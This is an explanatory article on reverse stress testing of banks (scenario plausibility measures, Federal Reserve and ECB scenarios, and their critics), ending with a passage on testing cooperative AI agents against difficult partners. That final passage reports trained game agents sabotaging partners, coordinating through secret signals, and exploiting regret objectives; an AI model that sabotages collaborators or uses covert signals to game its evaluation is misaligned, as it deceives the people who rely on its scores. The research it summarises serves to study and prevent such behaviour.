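A manager who tested the franc loans against the recession would have concluded that they carried almost no risk. In the worst scenario, however, €1 million of these loans would lose more than the €80,000 of capital that an 8 percent requirement would put behind them. The search added little for the euro loans, because GDP was already the main danger.

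The choice of k can also change the direction of the worst scenario. For the safer franc borrowers, the worst scenario at distance 4 is a stronger euro, at 1.765 francs, which slightly reduces the value of the interest margin that customers pay in francs, but the bank still makes €13,859. At distance 6 it is a much weaker euro, at 1.191 francs, which drives customers into default, and the bank loses €135,203. A tester who stopped at 4 would have thought the portfolio nearly safe and guarded it against a stronger euro instead of a weaker one.

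For the riskier borrowers at distance 4, the exchange rate alone accounts for 65.3 percent of the maximum loss, the franc interest rate for 0.4 percent and GDP for 0.1 percent. The remaining third arises only when the factors move together. The bank can reduce the danger by buying currency options that pay out when the franc rises. These can almost eliminate the exchange rate's effect on the expected loss, but only at one level of interest rates, and the actual loss can still differ from the expected loss.

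### Starting from the loss

A reverse stress test starts from a loss that would ruin the bank, which may be easier to specify than a plausible distance. *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) defines the task as finding the most likely scenario among all those that cause at least a given loss. If the loss is a weighted sum of the factors and the factors follow a bell curve, that is the scenario with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. For the two-factor bank and a loss of €60 million, it is a growth shortfall of 6.7 with a price fall of 39.8, at a distance of 60/14, or about 4.29. The two factors are in the same proportion as in the earlier search, so under these conditions the tester can start from either a distance or a loss and reach the same family of scenarios.

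The most likely scenario for a large loss can include gains on some holdings. Glasserman and colleagues examined a basket of currencies, half of it in British pounds and an eighth each in Australian dollars, euros, yen and Swiss francs. In the most likely scenario for a large loss, the yen rises by 1 percent against the dollar. The yen tended to rise when the pound fell hardest, so a scenario in which every currency fell would have been less plausible.

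In 2026 the European Central Bank asked 110 banks to devise a geopolitical scenario that would lower their core capital ratio by at least three percentage points. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the banks' triggers included wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and disrupted energy supplies, and about a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. Each bank had to choose the scenario most relevant to its own business, even if it was not the most likely one. The exercise therefore showed what each bank considered its weak points, but requiring a loss of that size did not by itself ensure that the scenarios were plausible.

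A supervisor cannot run every bank's loss models on thousands of candidate scenarios. Another variant, from *A severity function approach to scenario selection* (Mokinski, 2017), therefore replaces the models with a severity function, a rough score that reduces a whole economic path to one number. The user can guess the function's weights, estimate them from past data, or fit them to trial runs of the stress test. With a bell-curve forecast and a linear score, allowing a 1 percent chance of a worse score is equivalent to setting k at 2.33 in the earlier formula.

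For German banks, Mokinski gave high scores to paths with short-term interest rates above long-term ones, high rates overall and low output. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so this rate pattern reduces their income. The first search found a path with this pattern, with a short-term rate of 0.9 percent in 2017 and a ten-year rate of 0.3 percent. But output that year was 0.8 percent above the ordinary forecast and unemployment was lower, so borrowers would have had little trouble repaying. Mokinski judged the scenario not very adverse. The search had maximised the score correctly, but the score gave too little weight to a recession.

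### When the distribution is in doubt

Mokinski fixed the scenario by changing the forecast instead of the score. He required output to be 6 percent below the ordinary forecast after two years, used the forecasting model to adjust everything else, and searched again. The new scenario combined a deep recession with a fairly small gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and he preferred it to the others.

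*Cutting Edge introduction* describes a more general way to bring a human view into a statistical model, a method by the analyst Meucci and a co-author that accepts views about rankings, correlations and the risk of extreme outcomes. Such methods look for the distribution that satisfies the views and differs least from the original. An analyst in 2019 could have used one to bring a pandemic recession within the plausible region. But the distance used to measure the recession's plausibility would have been only as credible as the analyst's view, because that view had already changed the distribution from which the distance was measured.

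Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, go further and treat whole distributions as the scenarios. They start from a best guess, P₀, accept every distribution P that is close enough to it, and look for the one with the worst expected loss. Their main measure of closeness is relative entropy, which for a list of possible outcomes x is

I(P‖P₀) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/P₀(x)].

Suppose the best guess is that a recession has a 5 percent probability, and a bank would lose €100 million in a recession and nothing otherwise. A distribution that raises the probability to 15 percent has a relative entropy of 0.07. A tester who accepts every distribution up to 0.07 therefore allows for the possibility that the model understates the risk by a factor of three, in which case the bank's expected loss rises from €5 million to €15 million.

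In ordinary cases, the worst distribution is found by multiplying the original probability of each outcome by e^(θL), where L is the loss in that outcome, and then rescaling the results to add up to one. The number θ is as large as the limit on relative entropy permits. For the two-factor bank, this moves the average towards recession and leaves the spread unchanged. An entropy limit of 6 gives an expected loss of €48.5 million, the same loss that the search over single scenarios found at distance 3.46, because a distance limit of k corresponds to an entropy limit of k²/2. With this approach, the result also no longer depends on whether changes in the factors are measured as percentages or logarithms.

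The user still has to choose the radius by hand, and in the recession example a radius of 3.0 already includes a distribution in which recession is certain. The method also cannot add an event that the modeller left out, because any outcome with zero probability in the best guess has zero probability in every accepted distribution.

The most serious difficulty arises when losses have no upper bound and very fat tails, meaning that the probability of a loss falls too slowly as its size grows. Breuer and Csiszár prove that the worst expected loss is then infinite for any radius above zero, because moving a tiny amount of probability to a huge loss hardly changes the entropy but can raise the expected loss without limit. A simple loan portfolio doesn't have this problem, since a lender cannot lose more than it has lent. The tester can also choose another measure of closeness. If the measure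 is half the average squared change in relative probability, a radius of R raises the expected loss by at most √(2R) standard deviations.

### When correlations, tails and losses differ from the model

All these methods rely on past data to show how factors will move in a crisis. Summer and Breuer (2019), in *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests*, object that the distribution changes in a crisis. For example, from September 2011 the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, and the exchange rate barely moved for long periods. On 15 January 2015 the bank dropped the policy, and within hours the euro was worth about one franc. A covariance matrix fitted to the quiet years would have placed that day enormously far from the mean.

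A wrong correlation matters most when testing banks that rely on hedges. In the two-factor example, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the maximum loss at distance 3.46 only from €48.5 million to €54.1 million. Another bank might lose €5 million for each point of growth shortfall but gain €1 million for each point house prices fall, because it has bet against them. With a correlation of 0.9, the bet offsets most of the damage and the maximum loss is €15.5 million. If the correlation drops to 0.5, the maximum loss more than doubles, to €34.6 million.

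The same distance corresponds to a different probability if the distribution has fatter tails than a bell curve. Glasserman and colleagues fitted weekly returns on six stock indices to a t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes extremes more common, and estimated its shape parameter at 5. If the factors in the two-factor example followed this distribution with the same covariances, the chance of losing more than €48.5 million would be 0.33 percent instead of 0.03 percent. The ellipse would keep its shape and the worst scenario at each distance would be the same, but a tester who assumed a bell curve would greatly underestimate the chance of a loss that large.

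The loan study's 3 percent fall in GDP shows how large this error can be. That fall is 5.42 standard deviations below the average, and under a bell curve it would occur about once in 34 million years. Yet Austria's economy shrank by more than 3 percent in 2009, the year the study appeared. The study did not assume a bell curve, and nobody should use one to convert its distances into probabilities.

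Lopsided data cause a different problem, because an ellipse is the wrong shape for them. Glasserman and colleagues examined changes in the VIX, a measure of the volatility investors expect, during the worst 11 of 1,156 weeks for a broad index of American shares. An ellipse fitted to those weeks included too many combinations of a modest fall in shares and a small change in the VIX, and too few of a steep fall in shares and a large rise in the VIX. They propose building new scenarios from weighted mixtures of past extreme ones, which preserves the lopsided shape. This requires enough past extremes to mix, and they warn against relying on any single scenario, even the most likely one.

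The loss function can be wrong too. In the loan study, one bank's losses don't affect anyone else. Summer and Breuer add fire sales, in which banks that have lost too much capital sell assets, which pushes down prices and inflicts losses on every other bank that holds the same assets. The 51 European banks in their example had €7,270 billion of marketable assets and €1,368 billion of equity. A 1 percent fall in the value of those assets would wipe out more than 5 percent of the equity. A search that ignores fire sales may underestimate the worst loss, and may also pick the wrong scenario if fire sales make a different one more damaging.

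A loss model that reacts too weakly to the economy can make a fragile bank look safe, and a reverse stress test can reveal this. In the 2026 exercise, some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose three points of capital. The ECB notes that a bank whose scenario is more severe than is statistically plausible may have little risk on its books or models that are not sensitive enough. The distance of the scenario is the same in either case, so a supervisor would have to check the models against something else, such as the bank's losses in an earlier recession.

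## How bank supervisors choose their scenarios, and what critics say

Bank supervisors usually start from a story about how a crisis might unfold. They set a few central figures by rule or by comparison with past crises, then use economic models to fill in the rest. They rarely choose a scenario by searching a plausible region. Critics disagree about whether the resulting scenarios are too mild to expose weak banks or too harsh to be credible.

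### From a story to 28 variables

In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk. Share and property prices fall, households cut their spending and firms lay off staff. To turn this scenario into a test, the Federal Reserve needs a quarterly path for 28 variables, 16 for the United States and 12 for four foreign economies.

Unemployment comes first. If the rate at the start is u, its peak is

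the larger of 10 percent and u + r, with r between 3 and 5 points.

Unemployment was 4.5 percent at the end of 2025. Adding 3 to 5 points would have given at most 9.5 percent, so the 10 percent minimum applied. This minimum makes the rise larger when the economy is strong. Unemployment would have to rise by 6.5 points from a starting rate of 3.5 percent, but by only 3 to 5 points from 8 percent.

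For share prices, the Federal Reserve followed a rule that it had proposed in 2025:

fall in share prices = 50 percent + half of their rise over the past year

The adjustment cannot exceed 10 percentage points in either direction. In the draft scenario of October 2025, share prices fell 54 percent. Actual share prices ended the year up 16 percent, and the fall in the final scenario became 58 percent. If shares had lost 20 percent that year, the rule would have set the fall at 40 percent. House prices in the scenario must fall until their ratio to disposable income is at least a quarter lower, or back at its low point after the 2007–2009 crisis.

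These rules make the scenario harsher after a boom. Without them, banks might have to raise capital in a recession, when they can least afford to, and could reduce it in a boom.

A small economic model then derives output, inflation and short-term interest rates from the path of unemployment. Unemployment peaks at 10 percent in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but output falls much less in the 2026 scenario, partly because the Federal Reserve had adopted a new model.

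The Board uses judgment to set the remaining variables, for which the 2025 proposal gives ranges. It set most of them near the top third of their ranges. For example, the proposal allows a fall in commercial property prices of 30 to 45 percent, and the Board chose 39. It put output in Europe and Japan about 7.5 percent below the ordinary forecast, the same gap that opened between April 2008 and early 2009. Eight banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock, and ten face the default of their largest trading partner.

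In the European Union, the European Systemic Risk Board draws up the scenario with the ECB, and the European Banking Authority runs the test. They start from the central banks' December forecast, choose shocks that reflect current risks to financial stability, and use several models to estimate how far those shocks would move each economy from the forecast. The Bank of England also bases its scenario on current risks, and publishes figures from the 2007–2009 crisis alongside it for comparison.

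| Test | What sets off the crisis | Fall in output | Banks' combined core capital ratio, start and low point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | Investors lose their appetite for risk | 4.6% | 12.8% to 11.2% |
| European Union, 2025 | Geopolitical conflict and trade barriers | 6.3% | 15.8% to 12.1% |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | A global supply shock that raises inflation | 5% | 14.5% to 11.0% |

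In the British scenario, unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, house prices fall by 28 percent and the Bank of England's interest rate rises to 8 percent. Because rates fall in the American scenario, the British test is much more likely to expose a bank that could not withstand a sharp rise in rates.

### The ECB's measures of severity

A list of falls and peaks does not show how severe or plausible a scenario is as a whole. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025), an article in an ECB bulletin, sets out several ways to measure both.

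Their backward-looking indicators compare a scenario with past recessions. Each variable gets a score:

score = 100 × (scenario value − average in mild episodes) / (worst past value − average in mild episodes)

If output fell by 1 percent in the average mild recession and by 5 percent in the worst one, a scenario with a 4 percent fall would score 75. Figueres and colleagues average the scores across variables. In one version, they give more weight to the variables that did the most damage to banks' capital in earlier tests. The 2023 and 2025 scenarios rank as the most severe.

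Scoring the variables separately cannot show whether their combination is plausible. The first forward-looking indicator therefore uses a statistical model of how eight variables move together in each euro-area country. It measures how far the model's random shocks would have to depart from their usual distribution to turn the official forecast into the adverse scenario. The answer takes the form of a biased coin, where 0.5 means no departure and values near 1 mean an extreme one. If the shocks follow a bell curve and only their averages shift, the measure is

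q = ½ [1 + √(1 − e^(−δ²))]

where δ is the typical shift per shock, in standard deviations. The right-hand column below applies this formula to the published values, so its figures are approximate.

| EU scenario | q | Typical shift per shock (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | about 0.93 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | about 0.90 | 1.0 |

A value of 0.90 means that the model's quarterly shocks would have to average about one standard deviation worse than expected for three years.

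Figueres and colleagues consider these values reasonable, partly because an earlier paper had described a scenario at 0.83 as "unlikely but not completely implausible". But q rises very slowly near the top of its scale, which makes that comparison less reassuring. Measured by relative entropy, which grows with δ², the 2023 scenario is more than twice as far from the forecast as one at 0.83. Figueres and colleagues also take a high q to mean that a scenario is both more severe and less plausible. They suggest a minimum of 0.8 for a scenario that is "severe, but plausible" but give no maximum, so q can be used to reject a scenario as too mild but not as too far-fetched.

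The remaining indicators take into account how fragile the economy already is. One combines 13 market indicators into an index of financial stress, then uses data since 2000 to estimate how badly output might do at the scenario's level of stress. The output paths of the 2023 and 2025 scenarios both fall within the worst part of the projected range, and the 2025 path is further into it. A drawback is that the scenario's own market falls feed into the index, so a more severe crash makes the same fall in output look more plausible.

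Another indicator uses the level of debt and asset prices, because the same shock does more damage when households and firms owe more. The risks from debt and asset prices were lower in 2025 than in 2023 or 2021, so it took larger shocks to produce a given recession. The shocks behind the 2025 scenario would have caused a recession 0.9 percentage points deeper than the official scenario's in 2023 and 3.0 points deeper in 2021.

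EU scenarios therefore grew more severe up to 2023. They then either eased slightly or became a little harsher, depending on whether the measure accounts for these risks. Figueres and colleagues offer the framework as background for future discussion of scenarios, so the ECB has not committed to a target value.

### Banks that passed and then needed rescue

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. The pass mark was a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6 percent, and Tier 1 is a broader measure than core capital. Seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The two Irish banks in the test both passed, Allied Irish Banks with 6.5 percent after the imagined crisis and Bank of Ireland with 7.1 percent. Four months later Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue programme, in large part because of its banks. In March 2011 its central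 bank, which had hired outside consultants to estimate loan losses, told four banks to raise €24 billion.

The European Banking Authority ran the next test in 2011, with 90 banks and a pass mark set at a core capital ratio of 5 percent. Eight banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed with 10.4 percent. That October, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian business for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

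Only in the Irish case was the main problem that the test underestimated losses. Dexia had funded long-term bonds with short-term loans, and it ran into trouble when lenders stopped renewing the loans. A deeper recession in the scenario would probably not have exposed this weakness, because the test measured capital, not access to funding. The scenarios also left out a default by a euro-area government, although Greece restructured its debt in March 2012. In December 2011 the European Banking Authority raised the required capital ratio to 9 percent and made banks count government bonds at market prices. Under those rules, the capital shortfall was about €115 billion.

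Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, gave a more general explanation in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012). They argued that tests run in good times give poor early warning, because banks look strongest just before a crisis. Asset prices are high, few borrowers default, and models fitted to those years predict small losses even from a large shock. During a crisis, tests can help governments decide which banks need capital. In 2009, for example, the United States told ten of its 19 largest banks to raise about $75 billion, and offered public money to any that could not raise it.

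Supervisors address the problem mainly with rules that make scenarios harsher after a boom. These rules increase the size of the shock, but the loss models may still underestimate how many borrowers would default.

Dowd (2015), in *No Stress II*, attacks the Bank of England more broadly. The scenario for the Bank's first annual test, in 2014, had output shrinking by 3.2 percent, unemployment rising to 11.8 percent and inflation reaching 6 percent. Dowd objects that the Bank had promised several scenarios but used only one, which he considers too mild. He also thinks the pass mark, a capital ratio of 4.5 percent, was far too low, particularly because banks calculate the ratio on risk-weighted assets, which are much smaller than their total assets. A low pass mark can make a test lenient even when its scenario is severe. A bank whose risk-weighted assets are 40 percent of its total assets,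 for example, can pass with capital worth only 1.8 percent of the total.

Dowd's most serious charge is that supervisors have an interest in announcing that banks are safe. As far as he knows, every regulatory stress test ever run has concluded that the system was sound. The claim is too strong, since the American test of 2009 found most of the banks it covered short of capital. Even in the British test of 2014, the Co-operative Bank ended with a capital ratio of −2.6 percent, and the Bank of England rejected its capital plan. The Bank of England also concluded that Lloyds and RBS, which passed with just over 5 percent, needed to strengthen their positions. But it declared the system as a whole sound, and within two weeks its former governor, Mervyn King, publicly doubted that conclusion.

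The Bank of England has since addressed some of these objections. From 2016 it held the most important banks to a higher standard than the 4.5 percent minimum, and in 2017 it added occasional exploratory tests that use a different kind of scenario.

The latest American results have raised the same suspicion. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the banks' combined capital ratio fell by less than in any test since the Federal Reserve reformed the system in 2020. Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, asks whether the tests are stressful enough. The small fall is weak evidence that the tests are not stressful enough, because it partly reflects the banks' improved interest income.

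### Is the recession too deep to be credible?

Banks and some financial economists make the opposite complaint. Gavell, Kritzman and Kulasekaran point out in *Severe but plausible* that, after the Covid-19 crisis began, the Federal Reserve described its scenarios as plausible without offering any way to measure plausibility. If the scenarios are not reasonably plausible, banks are holding capital against them that could have supported lending and economic growth.

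Gavell and colleagues measured the scenarios' Mahalanobis distance and found that, under conventional statistical assumptions, the scenarios were "not even remotely plausible". They propose two remedies. The first changes the scenarios just enough to make them marginally plausible under a bell curve. The second keeps the scenarios as they are and replaces the bell curve with a distribution based on historical data, under which they are more plausible.

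The second remedy weakens the original finding because it suggests that much of the implausibility came from assuming a bell curve. That assumption had also made Austria's 2009 recession look almost impossible. In April 2020, American unemployment rose well above the 10 percent that the Federal Reserve's rule usually produces. But Gavell and colleagues are right that a supervisor who calls a scenario plausible should be able to say how they measured plausibility.

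Bank representatives made similar objections to the 2026 scenario. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) responds to the five comments it received, one of which called the scenario "overly severe and implausible" and objected in particular to the path of share prices. The new rule allows share prices to fall by up to 60 percent, more than in the 2007–2009 crisis, and at over twice the fastest pace ever recorded across three quarters.

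The Federal Reserve answered that share prices had fallen by 46 to 48 percent in three earlier recessions, and that a scenario should look ahead, not just repeat the past. It also defended the speed of the fall, noting that in past slumps an average of 63 percent of the decline came in the two quarters before the low point, and that a single quarter accounted for 88 percent in 1962. Two-thirds of the decline in the 2026 scenario comes in the first quarter, which is fast but, by this evidence, has a precedent.

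The same commenter argued that the variables would not move together in this way. The Federal Reserve accepted that the combination might not match any particular recession since the Second World War, but replied that no two recessions are identical. Even so, several moderately extreme values can be very unlikely in combination. Suppose that a severe recession is equally likely to leave each variable anywhere in its range. Five variables would all land in the top third of their ranges in one severe recession out of three if they always moved perfectly together, but in only one out of 243 if they were independent. The true frequency is somewhere between these, and a measure such as the Mahalanobis distance or the ECB's q would help to estimate it.

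The Federal Reserve conceded more on market volatility. A commenter noted that volatility stays near its peak for longer in the scenario than it ever has in reality, and suggested a path that falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The Federal Reserve agreed that such a path might fit history well, but kept its own path because that one suited a story in which the economy keeps deteriorating for more than a year.

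### When banks know what is coming

A supervisor that publishes its rules makes the next scenario easier to predict. One commenter told the Federal Reserve that such tests would be "more easily gamed" by banks and would give the public "false comfort."

In the two-factor example, suppose the supervisor announces a scenario with a growth shortfall of 6 points and a house-price fall of 30 points. A bank that loses €5 million for each point of growth shortfall and gains €1 million for each point that house prices fall would lose nothing, because the two effects cancel. But it would lose about €35 million if growth fell short by 3.5 points and house prices stood 17 points above their average, a scenario no further from the average than the announced one. When losses are weighted sums and there are more factors than scenarios, a bank can always find a portfolio that loses nothing in the test but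 can lose money in other scenarios.

In the latest American test, banks also had time to adjust their balance sheets after seeing the proposed scenario. The Federal Reserve published it on 24 October 2025 and tested balance sheets as of 31 December. In earlier years it had published the scenario by mid-February, after the balance-sheet date. It has since asked for views on moving that date to 30 September, mainly to deal with late data, though the change would also remove the time to adjust.

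More evidence shows that stress tests are predictable than that banks exploit this predictability. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated across the banks that took both. Such predictability makes it easier for a bank to prepare, but the correlation would also be high if banks just kept the same kinds of loans.

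Fixed rules can also go out of date, so that companies can pass a test without gaming it. This happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies that the government took over in September 2008. Their regulator had published its stress test in detail and used it to set their capital. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates while the rule was in force, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild.

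Critics also worry that banks will use public consultation to soften their own test. In the first round of consultation, the main scenario became slightly harsher between the draft and the final version because share prices had risen. But the Federal Reserve reduced the market shock for certain mortgage securities and commodities, and it excluded highly rated governments from the test of a trading partner's default. Some of these changes may be improvements, so they do not show that banks got what they wanted at the expense of safety.

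The Federal Reserve argues that banks and the public should be able to check a test that determines how much capital banks must hold. In December 2024, industry groups sued for more say. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) then opened the models to comment, along with new rules for designing scenarios. The Board approved final versions by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

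*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 in the Chinese financial press, reports that the Federal Reserve's final stress-test rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. Every year the Federal Reserve will invite comments on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks instead of one, and the worse result will count. This makes it harder for a bank to do well by preparing for only one shock, although it could still arrange its portfolio to do well in both. From 2028, capital requirements will depend on the average of a bank's last two results.

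The Federal Reserve expects the changes to make capital requirements about 50 percent less volatile from year to year. If each year's result were independent of the last, averaging alone would achieve this by halving the typical annual change. Averaging also delays the full effect of a worse result. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from three percentage points to five, its requirement will go up by one point in the first year and by another point a year later.

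Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said the tests would remain robust. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants supervisors to stop using the tests to set capital and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections.

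There is a strong argument for Appel's proposal. A test that sets capital has to treat banks alike and give similar results in similar years so that banks can plan, whereas a test that looks for weaknesses should change often and can differ from bank to bank. The Federal Reserve acknowledges part of this conflict in its reply to commenters, accepting that aiming for a steady overall severity gives less weight to specific current risks. The ECB's 2026 exercise, in which each bank had to devise its own scenario leading to a given loss, is closer to what Appel proposes, but results from 110 different scenarios would be a poor basis for comparing banks.

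## Testing cooperative agents with difficult partners that still want to cooperate

A difficult partner can react to the agent it works with, whereas the recession in a bank's stress test stays the same whatever the bank does. The partner can also stop cooperating altogether, as the cook who stood in a corner did.

In a cooperative game, searching for the partner that most lowers an agent's score produces partners with whom no agent could do well. Chess programs do not have this problem, because players are supposed to lower each other's scores and a defeat exposes a weakness. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a game in which two agents collect red or green coins and score a point each if they present coins of the same colour. Adversaries trained to minimise the scores of seven already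 trained agents collected no coins, and all seven agents scored zero, including one that had averaged 0.98 in training.

Training an agent with partners chosen to minimise its score can work when the agent does not need its partner. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of training agents for six cooperative tasks by pairing the agents with partners they had not met. In an Overcooked kitchen where each cook has every ingredient and tool on their own side, training with score-minimising partners gave the best results. In a foraging game where agents have to coordinate to collect apples, agents trained this way collected 19 percent of the apples, compared with 89.5 percent for agents trained with the paper's proposed method.

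Testers need difficult partners because an agent that works well with copies of itself may fail with other partners. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and help each other with a limited number of hints. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) describes independently trained agents that scored 20 to 22 out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves (self-play), but only 0 to 5 when paired with one another (cross-play).

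### From the lowest score to the highest regret

Suppose a tester is choosing among three partners for an agent that makes soup. One is a saboteur, one is easy to work with, and one has unfamiliar habits, such as passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it.

| Partner | Best score anyone could get | Tested agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner with unfamiliar habits | 100 | 20 | 80 |
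| Easy partner | 100 | 95 | 5 |

A search for the lowest score picks the saboteur. A search for the highest regret picks the partner with unfamiliar habits, because that is where the agent could have gained most by playing differently. In symbols,

regret = V(partner, best response) − V(partner, agent)

where V is the pair's expected score and the best response is the policy that scores highest with that partner.

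This use of regret goes back to PAIRED, an algorithm that Michael Dennis and colleagues published in 2020 for designing training environments such as mazes. PAIRED trains three agents together. The adversary designs a maze, and the protagonist and the antagonist each try to solve it. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This is zero if the maze is impossible or so easy that both solve it, so the adversary does best with mazes that only the antagonist can solve. The antagonist's score is only an estimate of the best possible score, so if the antagonist also does badly, the regret will look smaller than it is.

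A regret-maximising partner can cheat because, unlike the fixed walls of a maze, it keeps acting throughout the game and can treat one agent differently from another.

### Secret signals

The saboteur in the table could raise its regret from 0 to 100 by cooperating with a single accomplice. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how two cooks might do this. One cook puts a plate in a strange place at the start of the game. If the other picks it up, they cook normally. Otherwise, the first cook sabotages the game. An agent that has never seen the signal scores 0 where the accomplice scores 100, even if the two otherwise cook identically.

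Sarkar and colleagues met this problem while trying to generate a varied set of partners. They trained each new pair of cooks to score well in self-play and badly in cross-play with earlier pairs, which amounts to maximising the regret between them. The signal barely lowers a pair's self-play score, so training does little to discourage it.

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) trained new agents to do well with copies of themselves and badly with one of four existing agents. They measured sabotage by counting how often the new agents played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. Each such play takes one of the team's three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero. The new agents played such cards 1.1 to 2.4 times per game with the agents they had trained against, and 1.6 times with the others. This sabotage could explain their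 near-zero cross-play scores, so those scores were poor evidence of incompatible habits.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose hiding the partner's identity. At each step of training, a random draw decides whether the new agent is playing with its own copy or with the existing agent, and the algorithm reinterprets the whole game so far as if that partner had played it. This is possible in Hanabi because players cannot see their own cards, so the same moves are consistent with many deals. Sabotage fell to at most 0.1 times per game, about the rate at which a good agent makes mistakes or takes risks. Self-play scores stayed near 24, while scores with the existing agents rose from about 0 to between 1.9 and 9.1. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from real differences in habits. For example, when the existing agent preferred rank hints, the new agents used colour hints to mark playable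 cards.

Cooks in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, so the algorithm has no hidden facts to reinterpret. For such games, Sarkar and colleagues developed CoMeDi, which adds a kind of training they call mixed play. Each game starts with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play. At a random moment, without warning, it turns into ordinary self-play, and the cooks earn a reward for their score from then on. A cook that has already begun to wreck the game loses that reward. CoMeDi maximises

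self-play score − α × cross-play score + β × mixed-play score

where α and β are weights that the user chooses.

Sarkar and colleagues tried several values of β in a game where two players stand on a line of five positions. Both must move at every step, and they score by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The researchers trained one agent normally and a second to be incompatible with it.

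| β | Second agent's self-play score (maximum 2) | Cross-play score | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed play, the second agent looks the most different, but partly because of sabotage. With β at 1, it plays just like the first agent in about a quarter of games. Setting β to 0.5 avoids both problems here, but the method provides no way to know in advance which value will work.

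An agent trained on eight CoMeDi conventions, or ways of sharing the work, also did well with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen it averaged 3.68 with 25 human partners, compared with 2.08 for an agent trained by self-play and 3.25 for an expert human. But 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the convention that self-play had found, and three of the eight conventions resembled almost nothing that people did. A training partner can therefore act in good faith and differ from all the other training partners without resembling any likely human partner.

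### Partners that are rational

Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding a partner's identity cannot prevent all sabotage. Their example is a one-move game in which one player chooses a row of a table, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a game is too short for players to send signals or recognise their partners, and an algorithm is looking for two pairs whose members do well together but badly with members of the other pair. An obvious choice is A with C and B with E, because each pair scores 1 and mixing them scores 0. But if the first pair's column player switches from C to D, that pair still scores 0.9, and its column player now scores −1 with the other pair's row player. An algorithm that rewards low cross-play scores is likely to make this switch, even though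 D is worse than C whatever the row player does.

Their solution is to restrict the partners. A partner can be as awkward as the adversary likes, provided that its policy is a best response to at least one policy that someone could play:

minimise U(agent, partner), subject to partner ∈ BR(π′) for some policy π′

Here U is the score and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. This rules out D, because C scores higher than D when paired with A, B or any mixture of the two.

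To show how the constraint changes a test, Lauffer and colleagues use a game in which the tested agent chooses the row and the adversary chooses the column.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unconstrained adversary always plays E, and the agent gets −1 whatever it does. A rational partner cannot play E, because E is never a best response. If the agent always plays A, its worst rational partner plays D, which is a best response to B, and the agent scores 0. This failure is useful because the agent could fix it by playing B more often. If it plays A with probability p and B otherwise, its average score is p with a partner who plays C and 1 − p with one who plays D. The lower of these two averages is highest when p is one half, where both are 0.5.

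With neural networks, nobody can check every policy to see whether a partner is a best response to one of them. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm gets round this by never rewarding the adversary for hurting the tested agent. The adversary learns only to cooperate, in a separate copy of the game, with a third agent called the manipulator. The manipulator tries to behave in such a way that the habits the adversary picks up will suit the tested agent badly. Each round of training has four steps:

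1. A copy of the adversary takes one or more learning steps towards a higher score with the manipulator.
2. The copy plays with the tested agent.
3. The algorithm calculates how a small change in the manipulator would have altered what the copy learned, and adjusts the manipulator so as to lower the tested agent's score.
4. The real adversary takes one learning step towards a higher score with the adjusted manipulator.

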